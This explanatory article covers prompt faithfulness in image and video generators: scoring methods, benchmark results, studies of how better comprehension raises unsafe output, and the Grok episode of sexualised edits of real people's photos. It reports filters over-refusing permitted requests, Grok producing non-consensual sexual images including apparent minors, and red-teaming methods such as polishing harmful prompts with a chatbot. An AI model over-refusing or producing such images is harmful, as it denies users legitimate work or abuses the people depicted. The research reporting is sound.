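# Prompt Faithfulness and Harm Avoidance in Image, Video and Audio Generators

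## What prompt faithfulness is, how it is measured, and which harms are at issue

Image, video and audio generators are AI systems that produce media from a prompt, which is usually a written description. Widely used examples include OpenAI's GPT-Image models, Google's Nano Banana for images and Veo for video, ByteDance's Seedream and Seedance, and xAI's Grok Imagine. Prompt faithfulness is how completely an output contains the objects, counts, attributes, relations, text and actions that the prompt specified. Developers compete on it because an output that gets a detail wrong, such as showing four mugs when a designer asked for three, may be of little use.

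Some people ask generators for a nude picture of a classmate, or for footage of a candidate taking a bribe that nobody offered. A generator that follows instructions better will also follow these better, unless something stops it. Harm avoidance is the effort to prevent such outputs. Providers can refuse the request, alter it, check the result or label it, but each of these measures can also interfere with legitimate work.

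### How a prompt becomes an image

Most image generators follow one of two designs. The older is the diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture is left. On its own, this process would produce a plausible picture, but probably not the one requested. A separate network, the text encoder, therefore converts the prompt into numbers (an "embedding"), with similar numbers for prompts that have similar meanings. The denoising network uses the embedding at every step to steer the picture towards one that fits the words. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) represent the whole system as just an encoder and a denoiser.

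A detail that the encoder loses never reaches the denoiser. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GenEval 2* that CLIP, an encoder used in several popular models, accepts only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). The end of a longer prompt is cut off.

The newer design is the multimodal language model, a chatbot-style network that processes text and images together and generates the image itself. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining language understanding, reasoning and image generation in one architecture. Janus and Bagel are public examples. Typically, the network treats a picture as a sequence of coded patches and predicts them one after another, much as it predicts words. Other versions pass the language model's internal state to a denoising stage, so the two designs overlap. The makers of the leading commercial systems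 disclose little about how theirs work. With these models, users can write ordinary conversational instructions instead of strings of tags, and indirect wording often works.

Many systems of both kinds also use a language model to expand the user's prompt into a longer, more explicit one before it reaches the generator. Kamath and colleagues found that such rewriting raised the scores of all six models they tried it on, though one score barely rose.

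Video generators mostly denoise a whole clip at once, so the network has to determine both what each frame contains and how the frames follow one another. Prompts therefore specify actions, their order, camera movement and often sound. Generators can also take inputs other than text, such as reference images, which can be photographs of real people. *ProxyGenBench* (2026) tested models including Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and Wan 3.0 on clips of typically 15 seconds, giving them a text prompt, reference images, a guide video for the layout and motion and, where the model supported it, audio.

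### Faithful, realistic, recognisable

Praise for a generator's quality can refer to its faithfulness, realism or identity preservation. Faithfulness is how well an output matches the prompt. A crayon-style drawing of three red mugs on a blue table is fully faithful to a prompt with those words, even though it doesn't look like a photograph. Realism is how easily an output passes for a photograph or a recording. A crisp, well-lit image of four mugs is realistic but unfaithful to the same prompt. Identity preservation is how well an edited or generated output keeps a particular person recognisable. Suppose someone uploads a photo of a friend and requests the same friend in a raincoat. If the raincoat is right and the picture looks like a photo, but the face is a stranger's, only identity preservation has failed.

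The image generators that people prefer are not always the most faithful to prompts. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the faithfulness of 11 commercial image systems with their places in a public ranking based on visitors' votes on images generated from their own prompts. Recraft V4 ranked 29th with voters but fourth of the 11 for faithfulness, while HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th with voters but tenth for faithfulness. A popularity ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well a generator does what its users specify. Training can also widen the gap. When the researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to score higher on an automatic model of human preferences, its preference score rose by about 33% and its faithfulness fell by about 14%. This trade-off resulted from the training recipe, and a version that rewarded both qualities, run on another model, FLUX.1-dev,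 raised faithfulness by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%.

### FID, CLIPScore and TIFA

The oldest of the common measures, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), gauges realism. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). The calculation runs a set of generated images and a set of real ones through an image-recognition network, summarises each set by the average and spread of the resulting features, and reports the distance between the two summaries. Lower is better. When Heusel and colleagues damaged images with noise, blur or black rectangles, the distance rose steadily with the damage. The calculation doesn't use the prompts, so FID would stay the same if the outputs were shuffled and every user got somebody else's picture.

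CLIPScore does use the prompt. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to grade captions written for an image, and researchers on image generation later turned it round to grade images made for a prompt. CLIP converts the text into a vector **c** and the image into a vector **v**, each 512 numbers long in the version they used. The score is

CLIPScore(**c**, **v**) = 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0), where cos(**c**, **v**) = (**c** · **v**) / (‖**c**‖ ‖**v**‖).

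The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches the scores to roughly 0 to 1. The measure is fast and handles nouns well. Given a correct caption and a copy with one noun phrase swapped (such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle"), it scored the correct one higher 87.2% of the time.

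In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023) suggest two reasons why CLIP handles numbers poorly. CLIP was trained to match captions to pictures from the web, and the noun is usually enough to find the match, so CLIP gains little from learning to register a word like "three". Exact counts are also rare in captions. When the researchers filtered 400 million captioned images, they found over 158,000 usable examples for "two" and only around 100 for "ten". Earlier work they cite found that CLIP responds mainly to nouns and often ignores adjectives, numbers and prepositions.

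A picture with four mugs doesn't match the prompt "three red mugs on a blue table", but it contains everything CLIP registers strongly: mugs, table, red and blue. If the cosine is 0.32 for both this picture and a correct one (invented figures, but within the usual range), both get a CLIPScore of 0.80. The wrong picture can even score higher, and Yousaf and colleagues show examples in which an image with the wrong count or colours did.

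Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, replaced the single comparison with a quiz. A language model, GPT-3 in the original, picks out the elements of the prompt, sorts them into categories such as counting or colour, and writes two questions for each. One has "yes" as its correct answer, and the other has the element itself. A text-only model then answers the questions from the prompt, and the procedure drops any question on which the two models disagree. Finally a visual question-answering model answers the remaining questions from the image alone. With N questions, the score is the share answered correctly:

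TIFA = (1/N) × (number of questions whose answer from the image matches the answer from the prompt).

For the mugs, the quiz might look like this, with the marks that the four-mug picture would earn from an accurate answering model:

| Element | Yes/no question | Question with a choice of answers | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| mugs | Are there mugs? | What objects are on the table? | 2 of 2 |
| three | Are there three mugs? | How many mugs are there? | 0 of 2 |
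| red | Are the mugs red? | What colour are the mugs? | 2 of 2 |
| on | Are the mugs on the table? | Are the mugs on or under the table? | 2 of 2 |
| blue | Is the table blue? | What colour is the table? | 2 of 2 |
| table | Is there a table? | What are the mugs standing on? | 2 of 2 |

The picture scores 10 out of 12, or 0.83, and the breakdown shows that the error is in counting. A picture of three blue mugs on a red table would fail the four colour questions and score 0.67, even though it contains every object and colour in the prompt.

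On 800 images that people had rated for faithfulness, TIFA scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. A correlation of 1 would mean the same ranking. TIFA's accuracy depends on the model that answers its questions, and the best one tested in 2023 agreed with human answers on 84.5% of them. The choice of measure also matters for safety research, since Yousaf and colleagues found that safety training can lower TIFA scores while barely worsening FID and CLIPScore.

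TIFA's weak point is that it uses an average, so an image can get a fairly high score, such as 0.83, without showing what the user asked for. Some later tests therefore pass an image only if every element is right. Ban and colleagues keep the average but link the questions, so that if an image contains no mugs, the questions about the mugs' colour and number fail automatically. Otherwise an image of three red glasses might get credit for the colour and number when the prompt asked for three red mugs.

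### Where current models stand

Image generators have improved quickly on simple prompts. GenEval, a test that Ghosh and colleagues published in 2023, has 553 short prompts covering one or two objects, their colours and positions, and counts of up to four. When Kamath and colleagues had people mark the images, Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, got 42.5% right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana) got 96.7% with rewritten prompts, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

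GenEval's automatic scorer gave those same Gemini images only 82.1%. The scorer relies on an object detector and CLIP, and newer images no longer resemble the ones it scored reliably. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. *EPIC* (2026) reports the same problem. Of 227 images that the old scorer had failed, GPT-5.5 judged 190 correct. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) still includes GenEval results for continuity, but warns that the rankings can diverge substantially from human preferences. A 90% GenEval score in a 2026 press release is therefore almost no evidence of how the model compares with its rivals.

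GenEval 2 made the test harder by combining more requirements in each prompt. Each of its 800 prompts has three to ten "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, counts or relations. Qwen-Image scored best by human marking, getting 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 33.7% and 2.5%. Whole-prompt scores are lower mostly because every atom in a prompt must be right. If each atom independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, a three-atom prompt would be fully correct about 62% of the time and a ten-atom prompt about 20%, for an average near 38%. Models get counts, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing" wrong far more often than objects. Qwen-Image, for example, got 99% of objects right but only 60% of positions.

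Two tests from 2026 cover newer systems. Ban and colleagues took 310 long prompts, about 430 words on average, from real users of a public comparison site and split each into roughly 30 yes/no questions. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote the 801 prompts in *GenOlympiad* with AI help, choosing ones meant to make current models fail. Examples include 23 dice whose faces add up to 131 and a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The test has a strict score, which counts an image only if it meets every hard constraint, and a relaxed score, which gives partial credit.

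| Model | Ban and colleagues: constraints met (%) | Xi Hu and colleagues: strict score | Xi Hu and colleagues: relaxed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 85.5 | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Grok Imagine (xAI) | 84.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | not tested | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | not tested | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | not tested | 10.2 | 23.4 |
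| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 79.6 | 6.0 | 15.8 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 76.8 | 5.5 | 15.3 |
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 72.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| FLUX.2 dev (Black Forest Labs, open-weight) | not tested | 3.5 | 10.3 |

The same Google model gets 85.5 on one test and 23.9 on the other. The first figure is the share of individual constraints met on hard but genuine requests. The second is the share of whole tasks completed, and because those tasks were picked for their difficulty, it doesn't indicate performance on everyday prompts. The first is probably closer to what a paying user experiences, though it depends somewhat on how the prompts are split into questions. When a different language model wrote the questions, every system lost 5 to 9 points, but none moved by more than one rank. On scientific illustrations, a third kind of material, *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) reports instruction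 faithfulness of 0.664 for GPT-Image-2 and 0.629 for Nano Banana Pro.

The trend in faithfulness is clearer than its absolute level. OpenAI's strict score nearly tripled between GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2.5. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, score much lower on these prompts. Much of the remaining failure seems to come from difficulty working out what to draw. When Xi Hu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew them, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. GPT-6 Astra, which draws by writing code for a web page, scored 40.5, but its pictures were less attractive.

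Evidence on video is thinner. *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026) reports that most leading models score above 95% on basic consistency from frame to frame and now differ in areas such as complex spatial relations. ByteDance's own report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), gives its model 3.57 for short written text in a video, against 2.17 for Google's Veo 3.1, and gives Kling 3.0 only 2.00 for text overlays. These scores deserve some suspicion because ByteDance was rating its own model against its rivals', and the models already have successors.

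### The harms

Research benchmarks tend to sort unsafe images by what they show. Leng and colleagues, for example, classify them as sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful or political. This suits an automatic classifier, which analyzes only the pixels. But many of the worst cases depend on facts outside the image, above all who is in it and whether that person consented.

Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. It need not deceive anyone, since a picture with a large "made by AI" label still humiliates the person it shows. An identical picture of an adult who consented falls outside the category, so it is impossible to tell from the image alone whether it belongs.

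Child sexual abuse imagery is sexual imagery of children, including wholly synthetic imagery. Consent is irrelevant because a child cannot give it, and many countries criminalize the material even when no real child appears. No version is permitted, so the only legitimate work that strict blocking puts at risk is non-abusive images, such as medical illustrations or ordinary family photographs.

Harassment covers images made to demean, threaten or frighten a particular person or group, such as a picture of a neighbour hanging from a tree. A cruel caricature of a colleague is harder to classify, because the same drawing can be a birthday joke or part of a bullying campaign.

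Political fakes are deepfakes about candidates, officials, elections or public events. A deepfake is synthetic or altered media that shows a real person or event in a way that did not happen. Most of the harm comes from their realism, since viewers would take a cartoon of the same invented scene as commentary.

Impersonation fraud uses someone's face or voice to obtain money or access, as when a caller with a cloned voice pretends to be a relative in trouble. The deception depends on identity preservation, and the words spoken may be innocent on their own.

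Image generators can also produce dangerous instructions that a chatbot would refuse to write as text, such as an assembly drawing for a weapon or a recipe for a toxic compound in structural formulas. Accuracy matters for these images, while realism and identity hardly do, and generators are still not reliably accurate. On the GenOlympiad tasks involving circuits, molecules and other notation, Nano Banana Pro met every constraint 25.6% of the time. Those tasks are deliberately hard, and OpenAI's strict score on them rose from 10.5 with GPT-Image-1 to 20.5 with GPT-Image-2.5.

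### Four possible outcomes

The provider's rules class each request as permitted or harmful. A generator should fulfil permitted requests and leave harmful ones unfulfilled, so it can err either by fulfilling a harmful request or by failing to fulfil a permitted one.

A permitted request can fail because the generator produced the wrong output or because a safeguard blocked it. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a request that the provider's own policy allows. Possible cases turn up even in benchmarks that don't test safety. *T2LSC-Bench* (2026) planned 7,200 images from six models but ended up 40 short because the providers' filters blocked pictures of a Disney storefront. GPT-Image-1.5 accounted for 24 of the missing images and Qwen-Image-2.0 for 16, while the other four models produced all of theirs. Whether those 40 blocks were over-refusals depends on each provider's trademark policy.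 In *Sci-VBench* (2026), a test of science videos, filters rejected six prompts sent to Gemini Omni Flash and two sent to Seedance 2.0, and these rejections look more like mistakes.

Benchmarks also differ in how they count such gaps. *Sci-VBench* averages over only the videos that were returned, whereas *ProxyGenBench* scores a missing video as zero. The same filter can therefore lower a model's faithfulness score on one benchmark and not affect it on another.

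A generator can leave a harmful request unfulfilled because a safeguard worked or because the model could not draw the scene. Both count as successes in a tally of harmful images, but a model's inability to draw the scene protects people only until a more faithful model comes out.

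## How better prompt following changes what a generator can be misused for

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's DALL·E image generator with one built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) lists three capabilities that set the new generator apart and create new risks: following detailed instructions, producing photorealistic images, and transforming images that users supply. OpenAI warned that these could cause harm alone or in combination.

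Instruction following, which is close to what prompt faithfulness measures, matters most for harms that depend on detail. OpenAI gives the example of schematics and instructions for making weapons. A diagram that is useless to a bomb-maker when its labels are garbled may become useful when the right labels are in the right places. Forged invoices and scenes of particular people doing particular things also depend on correct details.

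Photorealism makes the result believable, which matters most for political fakes and other deception.

Image-to-image editing lets users target more people. From text alone, a generator can depict only people whose faces it learned in training, and these are mostly public figures. Once it accepts uploads, anyone with a photo online can become the subject. OpenAI gives the example of altering a photograph in a way that hurts the person in it, and Grok users later did this on a large scale. A fake photo of a teacher drunk at a party requires all three capabilities, because the generator must reproduce the teacher's face, make the image look realistic and include the right props.

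### Seven open models with their safeguards off

OpenAI's list was a developer's judgement about its own product. In a paper for the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, Leng and colleagues measured whether models that understand prompts better also produce more unsafe images. They compared two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, with five multimodal language models: Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. All seven are public, so the researchers could switch off the external safeguards and see what images the models produced without them.

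The study used 1,184 prompts likely to produce unsafe images. Of these, 500 came from toxic posts on the message board 4chan, 404 from Lexica (a public gallery of AI images and their prompts) and 220 from an older research dataset called I2P. Another 30 consisted of harmful phrases in a fixed template, and the last 30 were longer, more detailed versions of those. Each model generated ten images per prompt, 82,880 in total. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, then labelled every image safe or unsafe. In a check on 400 images, its labels matched human labels 89.2% of the time. A prompt's unsafe score is the share of its ten images that the classifier flagged.

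On the long prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had a mean score of 0.280 and Turbo had 0.200. The multimodal models ranged from 0.300 for TokenFlow to 0.613 for Janus Pro. With only 300 images per model, the difference between TokenFlow and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is about six images, but Janus Pro produced more than twice as many unsafe images as either diffusion model.

Many of the diffusion models' images were damaged. Some showed black patches or meaningless shapes, and others showed the text of the prompt. The classifier nearly always labels such images safe. To find out how common they were, Leng and colleagues took 50 of the 4chan prompts and wrote a harmless version of each by replacing only the offensive words. For instance, a sentence about sex became one about a hug.

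| Model | Design | Damaged images, unsafe prompts (%) | Damaged images, harmless twins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | diffusion | 80.0 | 75.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | diffusion | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Janus | multimodal | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Bagel | multimodal | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| TokenFlow | multimodal | 0 | 4.5 |
| Janus Pro | multimodal | 0 | 0 |
| VILA-U | multimodal | 0 | 0 |

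Damage was about as common with the matching harmless prompts, so the diffusion models were failing on slangy, tangled sentences whatever the topic, rather than avoiding harmful subjects. When one prompt used a crude insult to say that a place was filthy, the diffusion models drew the words literally, while Janus and VILA-U drew squalid surroundings. Leng and colleagues conclude that the multimodal models look less safe because they understand more, not because their developers aligned them less well.

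The gap was starker in Chinese. When the researchers translated the 30 long prompts, both diffusion models scored zero because their images were damaged or unrelated to the request. Janus averaged 0.183 and VILA-U 0.243. The multimodal models also did worse in Chinese than in English. VILA-U scored nearly twice as high on the English versions, even after a filter had removed some of its images.

Leng and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that the language component of a multimodal model embellishes a toxic prompt in ways that make it more toxic. They had Bagel, Janus and Janus Pro rephrase the long prompts, and average toxicity fell from 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247. Janus Pro, the model with the highest unsafe score, produced the least toxic rephrasings. Rephrasing on request may differ from what happens inside the model when it generates an image, but the result doesn't support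 the rival explanation.

The other half of the study tested whether software can tell generated images from real photographs. The researchers used 2,000 harmless captions as prompts and ran four detectors, two of them commercial. Images from the multimodal models were generally harder to detect. On one set of captions, the detector AIorNot-SigLIP2 recognised 47.8% of Janus's images and 60.0% of VILA-U's as fake, compared with more than 81% for either diffusion model. Most of this gap came from the detectors' training data. After the researchers trained another detector, DE-FAKE, from scratch on images from all seven models, it detected over 90% of the images from each.

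The retrained detector became less accurate on some models' images as the prompts grew longer and more detailed. Its accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 79.9% on TokenFlow's images and from 98.2% to 87.7% on VILA-U's, but stayed near 99.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's. Leng and colleagues think the multimodal models turn the extra detail into more coherent and realistic scenes. If so, giving these models a more detailed prompt produces an image that is closer to the request and harder to detect as AI-generated.

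### An illustration with 100 requests

The damage rates in this example are Leng and colleagues' figures, and everything else is a simplification. Suppose 100 people each send one harmful request to a generator with no safeguards, and every undamaged image gives the sender what they wanted. A model that damages 80% of its images delivers 20 usable ones. A model that damages 4.5% delivers 95.5 on average. To bring that back down to 20, a safeguard would have to block

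1 − 20/95.5 ≈ 0.79,

or about 79% of the usable images. A safeguard that blocks only half would leave about 48, more than twice as many as the older model delivered with no safeguard at all.

Poor comprehension is nonetheless a terrible safeguard. If another 100 people send harmless requests in the same awkward style, the older model serves about 25 of them and the newer one serves 96. If a check on the newer model stops 79% of the harmful images and mistakenly stops 5% of the harmless ones, the model still serves 91 of the harmless requests, and the harmful total falls back to 20. Better comprehension is therefore worthwhile if checks can reach such rates, and OpenAI reports higher rates for its deployed system, on its own test prompts.

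### How much of the gap is comprehension?

The seven models differ in training data as well as prompt comprehension, and a model trained on more pornography may simply be better at generating it. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured the effect of data alone by training the same generator several times with different shares of unsafe images. On a test in which nine out of ten prompts were adversarial, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training images to 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe.

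So data alone changed the result by about ten points. On long prompts, Janus Pro led the two diffusion models by 33 and 41 points. Those leads look too large for data alone to explain, though the two studies used different prompts and classifiers. Data could easily explain TokenFlow's leads of 2 and 10 points.

Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, but 13.6% of the outputs were still unsafe. Model size made little difference, as a model three times as large, trained on the cleaned data, produced 16.3%. They infer that the generator composes unsafe scenes out of individually safe parts. A generator needs the same ability to draw an astronaut on a horse, so that ability would be hard to remove without hurting faithfulness.

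They also fine-tuned the cleanest model on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all safe according to the four classifiers, and its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest this happened because the extra training made the model more capable and its images more realistic. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, ordinary work to improve image quality can undo some of the safety gained through careful data selection.

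Another problem with using the damage rates to explain the long-prompt scores is that Leng and colleagues measured damage on 4chan sentences. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large can't have damaged 80% of its images on the long prompts, because 28% were clear enough for the classifier to flag, so damage must explain less of the gap there. The ranking also depends on the classifier. When Leng and colleagues used a second one, which agreed with people less often (73.5%), Janus scored 0.313 on the long prompts, below both diffusion models (0.383 and 0.337). The other four multimodal models still scored above both diffusion models.

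Clear wording may remove much of the difference. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts in fluent, unambiguous English, and ended up with 6,432. They gave each model two attempts per prompt and counted how often at least one image was risky. Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion model, averaged 92.3% across 14 categories, and Janus Pro averaged 88.8%. The comparison favours Stable Diffusion 3, because the researchers had screened the prompts on it and on FLUX and dropped those that didn't work. Still, a diffusion model will evidently draw most harmful requests once it can parse them. Anyone with a chatbot can polish prompts this way, so damaged images probably protected people mainly from users who wrote unclear prompts.

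Zhang and colleagues ranked eight open models by general capability and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between capability and average risk. They suggest that stronger models follow instructions better and so can produce more complex harmful scenes. The results for individual categories support this. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the weakest of the eight, produced a risky image for 52.6% of the prompts about illegal trade and 73.7% of those asking for logos. For Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 91.6% and 98.2%.

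Explicit pornography doesn't fit the pattern. The weakest model scored highest, at 97.6%, while PixArt, also one of the less capable models, scored only 20.8%, apparently because its developers had suppressed such content. Naked bodies are easy to draw, so whether a generator produces them depends more on its developers' choices than on its ability to follow prompts. Friedrich and colleagues found something similar over time in 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The unsafe share of outputs rose by about six percentage points a year, with hate and self-harm rising fastest and nudity staying flat. The overall correlation with release date was moderate (0.58), and they name differences in developers' policies as another possible cause.

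These are all open models. The only closed one that Leng and colleagues tested was the old DALL·E 2, and its score of 0.010 on the long prompts mostly reflects OpenAI's filters. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on current commercial systems in *FVH-Bench*. They wrote 669 requests for images whose use would do harm, such as forged records, fake login screens and diagrams of dangerous procedures, and sent them to 11 generators from OpenAI, Google, xAI and others. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. Three AI judges then gave each image two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well it matched the prompt and one for how fully it achieved the harmful aim.

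Across the 11 generators, the rank correlation between these two scores was 0.96. That sounds like proof that faithfulness and harm rise together, but it is close to circular, because both scores grade how well an image fulfils the same harmful prompt. It would be more telling to compare harm with faithfulness on harmless prompts. Four of the generators also have strict scores on GenOlympiad, the test of deliberately hard tasks described earlier:

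| Generator | GenOlympiad strict score (harmless tasks) | Zhu and colleagues: harmful aim achieved (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 4.84 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 4.93 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 4.91 |
| Nano Banana | 5.5 | 3.93 |

The original Nano Banana comes last on both. The other three models show no pattern, perhaps because they are all near the top of the harm scale. Four models are too few to draw a conclusion from.

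Other results from Zhu and colleagues show which parts of faithfulness matter. When the researchers controlled for the generator and the prompt, images with better text and data achieved the harmful aim more fully (a partial rank correlation of 0.44), and images with better structure and layout were more usable for it (0.43). They also had five people rate 100 images against text versions of the same content. The raters found the images more useful for every type of harm, with the largest gaps for fabricated evidence and fake interfaces. This makes sense, since a tidy bank receipt is more convincing than a typed claim that a payment went through.

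The case that better comprehension leads to more harmful output is fairly strong for scenes with many parts and for images with text, but weak for simple nudity. None of these studies measures how many people were harmed.

### Harmful images that nobody requested

Better prompt following also has a safety benefit, because an unfaithful generator can give an innocent user something unpleasant. If the prompt is "a woman on a beach in a winter coat" and the model leaves out the coat, its training data determines what she wears instead, and women on beaches in that data mostly wear very little.

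A central concern of early safety research was that models drift into unsafe content. In 2023 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues published Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers the denoising process away from such content. The paper's subtitle calls the drift "inappropriate degeneration". The same work introduced I2P, a set of about 4,700 prompts that real users had posted on Lexica. Zhang and colleagues found that 32% of the images generated from I2P were risky, compared with 74.1% for their own prompts. They think older prompt sets like I2P produce risky images mainly because of ambiguous wording and the randomness of the generators.

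Recent models seem to rarely produce harmful content that the prompt didn't request. Friedrich and colleagues tested 1,000 safe prompts and found that between 0.5% and 1.5% of the resulting images were unsafe, which they attributed to classifier noise. The rate stayed in that range regardless of how many unsafe images the training data contained. *InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, covers five newer open models. At most 3.2% of the images from any group of harmless prompts were risky, even though some of the prompts were deliberately borderline. For risky prompts, the rates ranged from 21.6% to 94%.

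Better faithfulness could plausibly have lowered the rate, but this is unproven because neither study ran an old and a new model on the same innocent prompts. The obvious alternative explanation is cleaner training data, but Friedrich and colleagues' result counts against it.

Suggestive prompts can still produce explicit images. In the Alibaba team's tests on the pornography-related part of I2P, the rate ranged from 3.2% (FLUX.2-klein-base-9B) to 16.5% (Z-Image-Turbo). Leng and colleagues used 220 I2P prompts that had already led to an unsafe image, and by their second classifier, four of the five multimodal models scored higher on these than both diffusion models. A model that is good at picking up hints will presumably pick up sexual ones too, and it's debatable whether the resulting image counts as unrequested.

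Faithfulness to a prompt also doesn't determine the details the prompt leaves out. In images generated from ten sexual prompts that Leng and colleagues wrote without mentioning gender, 80% of the people looked female when the generator was Bagel, compared with 18% when it was Janus Pro.

The benefit could still be large in numbers, because harmless requests presumably far outnumber harmful ones. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, each percentage-point drop in the rate of accidental harmful content would prevent 10,000 such images a day. But an accidental bare chest is usually a smaller harm than a fake nude of a named classmate, and the two harms fall on different people, so sparing other users unpleasant surprises doesn't help the classmate.

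### Dangerous biology in an infographic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a set of rules for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it judged that these rules required no new tests for the launch. By April 2026 that judgment had changed. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the new generator follows instructions much better, knows more about the world and can render dense text. In its thinking mode, it can also search the web before drawing.

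OpenAI wrote prompts for images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins, and asked a bioweapons expert to assess the results. The expert judged the images accurate enough in "limited cases" to potentially help a novice with harmful tasks.

It is hard to say how serious this is because OpenAI doesn't say how many images the expert saw or how many were dangerous, and it reports no comparison with what a novice could find in a library or get from a chatbot. The result also reflects more than prompt faithfulness. A request for an infographic on making a toxin doesn't contain the recipe, so the model must supply correct facts as well as draw them legibly, and an older generator might have failed at either.

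OpenAI treated the model as though it had reached the framework's "high" level of capability in biology. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and a reasoning model checks every input and output against it. If any image breaks the policy, generation stops. On a test set of 772 images in this category, OpenAI found recall and precision comparable to those of its text safeguards. It published neither figure, so outsiders can't tell how often the check blocks a legitimate biology diagram. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for patterns of misuse across conversations, and OpenAI sometimes suspends the account.

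## Editing photographs of real people: sexualised images made with Grok

A photograph uploaded for editing already shows the person's face, and usually the body, pose and surroundings, so the user only has to describe the change. SpaceDaily reported that in the winter of 2025–26, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, altered photos of real people with instructions as short as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes".

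Edits like these require little understanding of the prompt, because the model only has to change one thing and keep the person recognisable. This fits the earlier finding from open models that sexual output depends more on what developers allow than on how well a model follows prompts.

A prompt-layer check also has little information to work with. A swimwear shop editing a photo of its own model might type the same five words as a man editing a photo of his colleague. A check that also analyses the photo can estimate whether the person is real and roughly how old they are, but not whether they agreed to the edit.

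### The launch, the paywall and the block

Grok has a public account on X, the social network Musk also owns. Users could ask the account to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly. An abuser therefore needed no special software, and the woman in the photo might find the altered version on the network where she had posted the original. An earlier xAI product, the Grok Imagine app, had made it somewhat harder to use real photos, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). The federation and its partners had asked authorities to investigate that app in August 2025, four months before the surge of sexualised images on X.

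Gilmour (2026), in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*, dates the editing feature's launch on X to 29 December 2025. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for The New York Times, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They date the surge in interest to Musk's post. The post surely helped, but the feature was only two days old, so part of the fourteenfold rise would probably have happened anyway.

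On 8 January, X restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying users (Gilmour gives the date as 9 January). The number of images fell sharply. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the change merely made the abuse profitable.

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked such edits worldwide but blocked newly generated images of the same kind only where they are illegal.

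AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people in minimal attire, mostly women, appeared in about half of 20,000 images sampled on X from 25 December to 1 January, but in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January. AI Forensics infers that X had installed some safeguards. However, most of the drop must have come before the announced block. Unannounced changes may explain it, or the paywall may have driven away people who used Grok to undress strangers in photographs.

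A week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X had not extended the restrictions to Grok's app or website, where AI Forensics and the magazine Wired found that users could get images far more explicit than those on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding Grok images of people who appeared to be minors, and it reported the images to French regulators.

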